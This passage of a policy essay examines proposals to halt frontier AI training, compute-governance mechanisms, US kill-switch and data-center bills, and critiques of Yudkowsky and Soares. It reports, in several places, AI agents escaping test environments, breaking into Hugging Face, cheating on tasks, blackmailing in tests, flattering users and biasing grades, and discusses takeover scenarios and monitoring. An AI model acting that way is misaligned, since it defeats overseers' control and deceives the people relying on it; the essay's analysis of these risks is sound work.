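In 2023, a GPT-4 limit would have kept companies from going beyond the best model on the market. Companies now sell much better models, so the same limit would halt almost all work on new general models. Under the 2024 and 2025 versions, companies would not have to withdraw existing models, so people could presumably go on using them. But without a guarantee of safety, which no company can give, a company could train a new general model only if it was no better than one from March 2023, and hardly anyone would pay to do that. Further training of today's models would presumably have to stop too, since they already exceed the limit.

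The 10^25 FLOP figure could not achieve this by itself. DeepSeek-V3, near the frontier in 2025, took less than a third of that to train. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MIRI's team cites, 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 can train a model about as capable as 6 × 10^26 FLOP could when GPT-4 came out. The test of ability closes this gap, but someone has to predict the result before training starts, and inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller runs as GPT-4's level takes less compute to reach.

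PauseAI warns in its proposal that people may one day be able to train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. It suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training methods and restricting advances in chips. In 2025 PauseAI compared enforcement to government bans on illegal pornography, and in 2026 it pointed to limits on publishing dangerous biological research. Its position is much like MIRI's research ban, but with less detail about enforcement.

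### How PauseAI differs from Yudkowsky

| | PauseAI | Yudkowsky and MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| What ends the stop | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | No fixed condition; MIRI suggests many years of success in alignment research |
| Where the training ban starts | 10^25 FLOP, 10^12 parameters or roughly GPT-4's ability (2025 version) | Yudkowsky gave no figure in 2023; MIRI proposes 10^24 FLOP |
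| Should one country start alone? | Yes in 2024 and 2025; its leaders now ask for a treaty | Only a worldwide stop would work |
| Force | No penalties specified in 2024 or 2025 | Sanctions first, then military strikes if necessary |

The difference over how long the halt should last is mostly one of emphasis. PauseAI calls its demand temporary but accepts that the alignment problem may be unsolvable, in which case nobody should ever train such systems and the halt would be permanent.

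PauseAI has moved towards Yudkowsky's position on whether one country should go first. In 2024 it wrote that individual countries, especially the United States, "can and should" act right now, but it conceded that none could be expected to hold back for long if others did not. By mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes described the demand as a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause". They worry about strengthening the argument that China wins if the West stops.

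PauseAI and Yudkowsky differ most on the use of force. The 2024 and 2025 proposals list many ways to detect a forbidden training run but no penalty for one. Da Rui and Fournes want a treaty "with teeth" and a permanent body to enforce it, but don't say how that body would do so. This omission spares PauseAI much of the hostility that Yudkowsky met, but it also leaves the plan incomplete, because any government thinking of signing will ask what happens to a country that refuses. ControlAI, a group that lobbies for a global ban on superintelligence, is more direct. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour suggest export controls, sanctions and trade embargoes, and add that countries have a legitimate right to self-defense against any country that pursues superintelligence. They don't mention airstrikes, but military self-defense against a data center would probably involve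 them.

### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which Meindertsma co-wrote, gives the fullest account of how a pause might work in practice. It describes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that takes most of its mechanisms from earlier work at MIRI.

Some of the controls would be built into the chips. A FLOP cap would stop a chip or cluster from exceeding a set amount of computation. Under offline licensing, a chip would stop working unless its owner kept renewing a permit. Chips could also be built to exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of others, so that nobody could join small clusters into a large one. "Model locking" would restrict which models a chip can run. Officials would also keep a global register of chips, check buyers' identities and track each chip from owner to owner. Governments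 would limit chip exports and production.

Al Ramiah and colleagues base the limit on computation because tests of a model can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. They still use tests to update the limit. An expert panel could lower it whenever a new model matches an older one's performance with less computation. They cite as a precedent the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change the Act's FLOP threshold without a full vote in Parliament.

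As examples of existing thresholds, they mention 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster. But a cluster just under the second threshold, with about 100,000 H100s, could exceed the training threshold in about 28 hours. MIRI's limit of 16 chips avoids this problem but requires far more inspections. With a looser limit on clusters, enforcement depends almost entirely on controls inside the chips, and Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that these controls in particular are not ready.

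Some of the technology needed to enforce a pause may already exist. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, ASML's lithography machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan. Using them would stop production of new AI chips but leave existing chips running.

### Bans on new data centers

Many people who want to stop AI data centers have different demands from PauseAI's. Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the US Senate in March 2026, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez championed it in the House. It would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the 2023 pause letter at length. But according to *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce federal AI data center moratorium bill*,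 the conditions for lifting the ban also cover jobs, electricity prices, the environment and union labour. At least 12 states had similar bills by early 2026, and New York's would pause data centers above 20 megawatts for three years. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) records that the House version went to committee in June.

None of this would stop a training run in a data center that is already open. Leahy and Alfour oppose the idea for that reason, and because companies could build abroad or put the money into better algorithms. They cite an estimate that training a model equal to GPT-2, an early OpenAI system, once cost about $43,000 and now costs $73. They also call a ban by the United States alone "unilateral disarmament", since China would have no reason to follow. They prefer an agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined.

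The bill's limits on chip exports partly address Yudkowsky's objection that a data center abroad is just as dangerous, but they would not affect chips already abroad or chips that other countries make for themselves.

These objections show that a construction ban can't prevent superintelligence, but it would probably still slow American companies. They would not be spending so much on buildings if they could get equally good results from better algorithms alone. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what governments do with the time. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders went further in September and took up the idea of banning superintelligence itself, which is much closer to what ControlAI and PauseAI want.

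### Powers to switch off a running system

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, deals with finished models and puts no limit on training. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down or doing something unintended that kills at least ten people. A company could appeal but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost it $20 million a day. The bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

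Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill exempts incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it might well not have applied to the breach. It was still in committee in late November, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

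A legal power to order a shutdown is also of little use if nobody can carry it out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report, examines cutting a data center's electricity as a last resort. It finds that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this fast enough. Officials might not know where the system was running, their legal authority is uncertain, and backup power might keep the data center running, as it did in two recent incidents where data centers lost their connection to the grid. If a company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

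In one of their scenarios, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for cyber operations and loses control of it. The model's original developer can't switch it off, because the firm runs its own copy on rented computers. The kill switch bill probably wouldn't cover this case, since such a firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from the system.

The Brown findings, if anything, help the campaigners. People who dismiss the danger often assume that someone could just shut down a rogue system, but Colgan and colleagues show that in the United States this would be slow and might fail. A kill switch also works only if the first serious incident leaves people able to respond, and Yudkowsky expects that it won't. The findings don't count against a planned halt, which would give owners months to comply and would start with the largest sites. A rogue system could run at smaller sites, which are more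 numerous and harder to find, because running a model takes far less computing than training one.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The suspect in the April 2026 firebombing of Altman's home had a slight link to PauseAI's Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack, but critics said that warnings of human extinction incite violence.

The link is weak evidence. Around two hundred people a month apply to volunteer with PauseAI, and it can't be responsible for everyone who uses its chat rooms. Its leaders also have a selfish reason to oppose violence. Da Rui and Fournes list being associated with violence among the main threats to the movement, and say it would be catastrophic if they did not respond quickly. They promise to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence.

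The charge is harder to dismiss when it concerns the campaigners' message. Someone who believes that a few companies are about to kill everyone may decide that violence is justified, even if a code of conduct forbids it. But the campaigners are not alone in giving the warning. Altman signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People need to hear the warning if it is true, and the right response to a false warning is to show why it is wrong. It is fair to ask campaigners to explain, every time, why attacking people would not help, as Yudkowsky did after this attack, though his argument won't persuade someone who only wants revenge.

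## What critics dispute, and the evidence

Many critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also fear superintelligence. They think Yudkowsky and Soares are far too certain, and they doubt that a worldwide halt is possible or worth the downsides.

### Is extinction the likely result?

Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, according to Kraus's (2025) Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Few others go that high. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has given 10% within 20 years and, on another occasion, more than 50%. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes both figures in support of MIRI's case. The philosopher William MacAskill suggests a 1% to 40% chance that AI systems will seize control from humans, who might or might not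 survive. He gave that range in an exchange with MIRI's Rob Bensinger, after Bensinger answered his book review in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. All these numbers are personal judgements, and Hinton's two answers suggest that people hold them loosely.

The harshest critics say the book has no evidence behind it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that its central claim is untestable. They founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer. They point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train a model until it seems friendly. Barnett and colleagues think this reply could be used to explain away any evidence.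 They argue that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without some specific sign.

The cookie example leaves out the fact that a chatbot, unlike the colleague, was rewarded thousands of times in training for looking friendly. People also know a great deal about their colleagues from other sources. Friendly behaviour from a chatbot is therefore some evidence of friendly aims, but weaker evidence than the same behaviour from a person.

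The book's online supplement lists real misbehaviour by AI models, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks and flattering users. Yudkowsky and Soares take this misbehaviour as a sign of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are ordinary human vices and that they are rare. Even if they are right, this isn't very reassuring, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too, as one reader of their essay observed on the Effective Altruism Forum. Their answer is also in tension with the charge that the theory is untestable. If human-like misbehaviour counts against the theory, then the theory makes predictions, and the two sides disagree about whether those predictions have come true.

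Much of the book's case rests on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced, yet it produced people who crave ice cream. Training might likewise produce an AI with aims its makers never intended. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection works only through genes, which hold nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every number in a model directly. They think upbringing is a closer parallel, since a child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably grow up to agree. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer to pause it, run tests and make changes.

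MIRI's staff concede some of this. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms grants that the analogy has limited value, and Bensinger says the argument doesn't need it. He argues that training for success produces a tangle of drives that happen to balance during training. Companies then patch the symptoms without understanding the causes, so a safeguard may fail when a user switches to Portuguese. This is a better argument because researchers can look for the tangle in current models.

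In *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier complains that Yudkowsky and Soares use facts about current AI only when they help their case. They treat it as ominous that engineers grow models instead of designing them, but Yudkowsky had already reached the same conclusion about the danger in 2006, when he expected engineers to write AI by hand. Collier also points out that companies have largely fixed the open hostility of early chatbots. She agrees that those fixes may not work on much more capable systems, but thinks an honest case would have mentioned them.

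The events of 2026 have strengthened the book's case somewhat. In several incidents, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from their test environments and acted online without authorisation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) features these incidents prominently in its review of the year since the book's publication, and describes agents coordinating to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and hides other important issues. The objection is fair, but the behaviour matters whatever it is called. Agents broke restrictions while pursuing tasks, which is a small version of what the book predicts, though nothing in these accounts suggests that they were trying to harm humanity.

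Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must want anything. When the reviewer reposted it, he cited a recent experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as a sign that AIs might be starting to want things. Models graded transcripts after learning that a bad grade would get the author "punished", and about 74% of their grades were favourable. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that a good grade would bring the punishment, 3% were favourable. This looks like a preference that nobody asked for. It is also recognisably human and rather kind, so it supports Barnett and colleagues' argument too.

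Even a hostile superintelligence might fail to take over. Kraus points out that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that people could make a takeover harder by tightening security at AI companies and biology labs and using cheap models to monitor powerful ones. Billions of other AI agents might also resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if nobody can steer these agents, they may cooperate against humans. The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* is more pessimistic than Kraus about security, comparing human plans for containing a superintelligence to a five-year-old's plan for trapping a parent and doubting that people would follow a good plan even if they had one. Kraus's defences look useful against an AI slightly smarter than its overseers, but much less useful against a far smarter one.

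The same reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is instead about whether engineers could build a system that is superhuman at answering questions but has no long-term aims. The book hardly argues that they couldn't. But AI companies are trying to build agents that act independently, because customers will pay for them, so companies may not choose the safer design even if it is possible.

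The reviews seriously undermine the 99.5% figure but do much less to show that the risk is small, and Kraus warns sceptics against declaring victory. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a similar position. It recommends the book to general readers for its explanation of the basic risk but rejects its thesis and policy advice.

### Is there only one try?

The book extends Yudkowsky's objection to trial and error, claiming that engineers get only one try at moving from AI too weak to kill everyone to AI strong enough to do it. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between the two. They compare AI to Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through the same middle ground, where people can observe failures and correct them. OpenAI made its models far more controllable this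 way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without any grand solution to alignment.

Collier thinks the one-try argument depends on a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from below human ability to far above it, and complains that the book gives the idea two sentences in its introduction. The Argument also says the weakest part of the case is the prospect of a lab stumbling into superintelligence overnight. Yudkowsky told Collier that his argument doesn't need a fast takeoff, and Bensinger notes that the AI in the book's own disaster story stalls at around human level. He compares gradual progress to giving a general one new soldier a day. However slowly the army grows, it eventually becomes large enough for a coup to succeed, and the general's loyalty before then is poor evidence of loyalty afterwards.

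This answers Collier only in part. An army of 10,001 is almost identical to one of 10,000, so if nothing else changes, the smaller army's good behaviour is quite good evidence of how the larger one will behave. The analogy works if the general has been waiting for the army to grow large enough, or if the general changes along with the army. Bensinger expects the second with AI, because much of its extra power will come from changes to the model itself. His argument therefore doesn't require a sudden jump in ability, but it does require the AI to have an aim that it hides or that shifts as it grows more capable. Experiments can partly determine whether current models have such aims, but the results are harder to trust when a model can recognise a test.

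As an alternative, MacAskill proposes that people use each generation of AI to help align the next, slightly stronger one. Bensinger expects this to fail because weak AIs will be stumped or confidently wrong, and AIs clever enough to solve the problem will also see that solving it is against their interests. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure that all this work will fall short, even with extra time. Bensinger gives reasons for pessimism but nothing that justifies near-certainty. As Kraus says, it is hard to rule out an AI capable enough to be useful and aligned enough not to murder people.

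There may be little time to learn from failures, though. Once AI fully automates AI research, MacAskill expects three to five years of progress in one year, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance to something much faster. Paul Christiano is a leading proponent of the view that progress will be gradual, but in 2018 he put the chance of a sudden takeoff at 30%. He later said he might raise it to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, and he lost. In November 2026, *AI #193* (Mowshowitz 2026) quoted a warning from Anthropic's share filing that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. None of this amounts to an overnight jump, but at that pace engineers may still be studying one model's failures when its successor is already in use.

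People noticed the agent incidents, survived them and could study them, much as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But outsiders can't learn from failures that companies keep secret, and OpenAI seems to have known about one of the incidents for months before disclosing it, according to Moody.

Kraus also found it implausible that Sable, the fictional AI in the book's disaster story, could solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics at the time, while its makers did no real safety testing and governments had no meaningful rules. A proof made with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026, and by then people were much more alert than in the story. Companies were testing their models, and Congress was considering the AI Kill Switch Act, but the main federal safety commitments were voluntary.

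### What would a halt cost?

MIRI's treaty would spare existing models and specialised medical AI, so the loss would be whatever better general models might have brought, such as earlier cures, cheaper energy and faster economic growth. Nobody knows how large that loss would be. The hopes and the fears both assume powerful AI, so someone who expects it to cure cancer within a few years can't easily argue that it will stay too weak to be dangerous, unless the cure comes from a system without aims of its own.

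Collier reports that mainstream AI safety organisations think nobody could implement the book's eight-chip limit and that it would "tank the global economy" if anyone did. She doesn't estimate the economic damage. The economic claim seems exaggerated if data centers stay open and stop only training. It is more plausible if inspectors have to switch them off because they lack good verification tools.

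MacAskill is more worried about the effect on other safety work. He thinks readers may decide that a ban lasting decades will never happen and give up. He also worries that governments might centralise AI so tightly that a few people could use it to seize power. He recalls trying to persuade a potential donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. The donor equated AI safety with stopping AI and thought that was a dumb idea, and MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME essay was largely to blame. This is a single anecdote, but it describes a real harm. Bensinger answers that calling a proposal unlikely can make it so, and that monitoring chips does not stop anyone from doing alignment research.

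Critics on the left think talk of extinction already does harm. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX urged a slowdown. In an opinion piece for The Intercept, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) called such warnings a convenient way to avoid harms that people already know about. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

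Lennard may be right to suspect the executives' motives, but those motives don't affect whether the danger is real, and Yudkowsky had been warning of it for many years before they did. A worldwide halt would also be an odd distraction for an AI company to choose, since it would end the company's main business. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* treats the two concerns as compatible and objects to private companies having so much power, whether or not it leads to extinction. Lennard's argument is stronger against the details of the plan. A ban on training would leave existing models in place, along with any surveillance or military use of them, so people who care mainly about present harms would still need other laws.

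An illustration with invented numbers shows how these costs compare with the risk. Suppose a halt lasts 20 years and delays treatments that would have saved 3 million lives a year. That is 60 million deaths, or about 0.7% of the 8.3 billion people alive. Suppose also that a nuclear war over enforcement would kill half of humanity. Ignoring overlaps, the expected share of humanity that dies is then

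- without a halt: the risk of extinction;
- with a halt: the remaining risk of extinction + (the chance of war × 50%) + 0.7%.

| Extinction risk without a halt | Extinction risk with a halt | Chance of war | Expected deaths with a halt | Fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 5% | 53.2% | Halt |
| 10% | 4% | 5% | 7.2% | Halt |
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 11.2% | No halt |
| 10% | 4% | 15% | 12.2% | No halt |
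| 1% | 0.4% | 5% | 3.6% | No halt |

A 10% risk can justify a halt, so critics can refute Yudkowsky's near-certainty without refuting his policy. But at 10%, the halt is no longer justified if cheating makes it less effective or if war becomes more likely. The lost treatments have little effect on the result in any row.

The table makes the halt look better in one respect, because it compares the halt only with doing nothing. MacAskill wants to try "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little. If these cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 6% without any danger of war, they would do better than the halt in the second row. Someone who also counts future generations might still prefer the halt, since it leaves a 4% risk instead of 6%.

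### Would rivals comply, and would a milder slowdown do?

MacAskill's main practical objection, which Bensinger quotes, is that stopping the leading companies gives the others time to catch up. If work resumed before anyone had solved alignment, more competitors would be racing. The objection is strong against a halt by the United States alone and weaker against a treaty that includes China.

China is far behind the United States in computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more power for the same work. The gap suggests that the United States has some time to negotiate.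 It might also give China a reason to sign, since a halt would stop the United States from pulling further ahead, but Beijing could equally see a halt as a plan to keep China in second place. The estimate compares only two sites and is not evidence of what either government would accept. A data center with 7% of Colossus 2's capacity could also exceed MIRI's limit on training runs very quickly.

One company, Anthropic, has slowed down on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that it had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, while continuing smaller-scale research. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI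 Futures Project modelled the training delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

Six weeks is 42 days, so on this estimate about 5% to 7% of the delay carries through to the date that matters. That fits Yudkowsky's claim that one company's restraint changes very little. The figure comes from a model, not observation, and it does not show that a joint slowdown would be equally useless, because rivals would then be waiting too. Amodei's decision counts a little against Yudkowsky's prediction that a company would replace any leader who tried to stop, but a six-week pause is much easier for investors to accept than closing the company would be.

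The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The accord is evidence that competitors can agree to common commitments within months. Nvidia's participation is also useful because any scheme to track chips would need its help. But these measures do not cap training or bind companies in China. Outside audits could eventually provide evidence for a halt, but they could also reassure people enough that development continues.

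The Argument doubts that the world will give up the wealth expected from AI without proof that superintelligence is possible, close and impossible to control. If the danger grows gradually, such proof may arrive in time for governments to act. If it grows quickly, waiting for proof is fatal, which is why the dispute over a fast takeoff matters so much for policy. Bensinger suggests that people who would support a halt only under certain conditions should at least state them publicly now. Doing so would have little downside for them and would give governments something to prepare for.

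In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64% of respondents said AI is developing too fast. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's long-standing argument that an outright ban would be more popular than the modest audits his colleagues propose, but it is just as consistent with support for Amodei's six weeks. People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to stop it, and those who do want to stop it would not necessarily accept inspectors, a 16-chip limit or a military strike on another country's data center.
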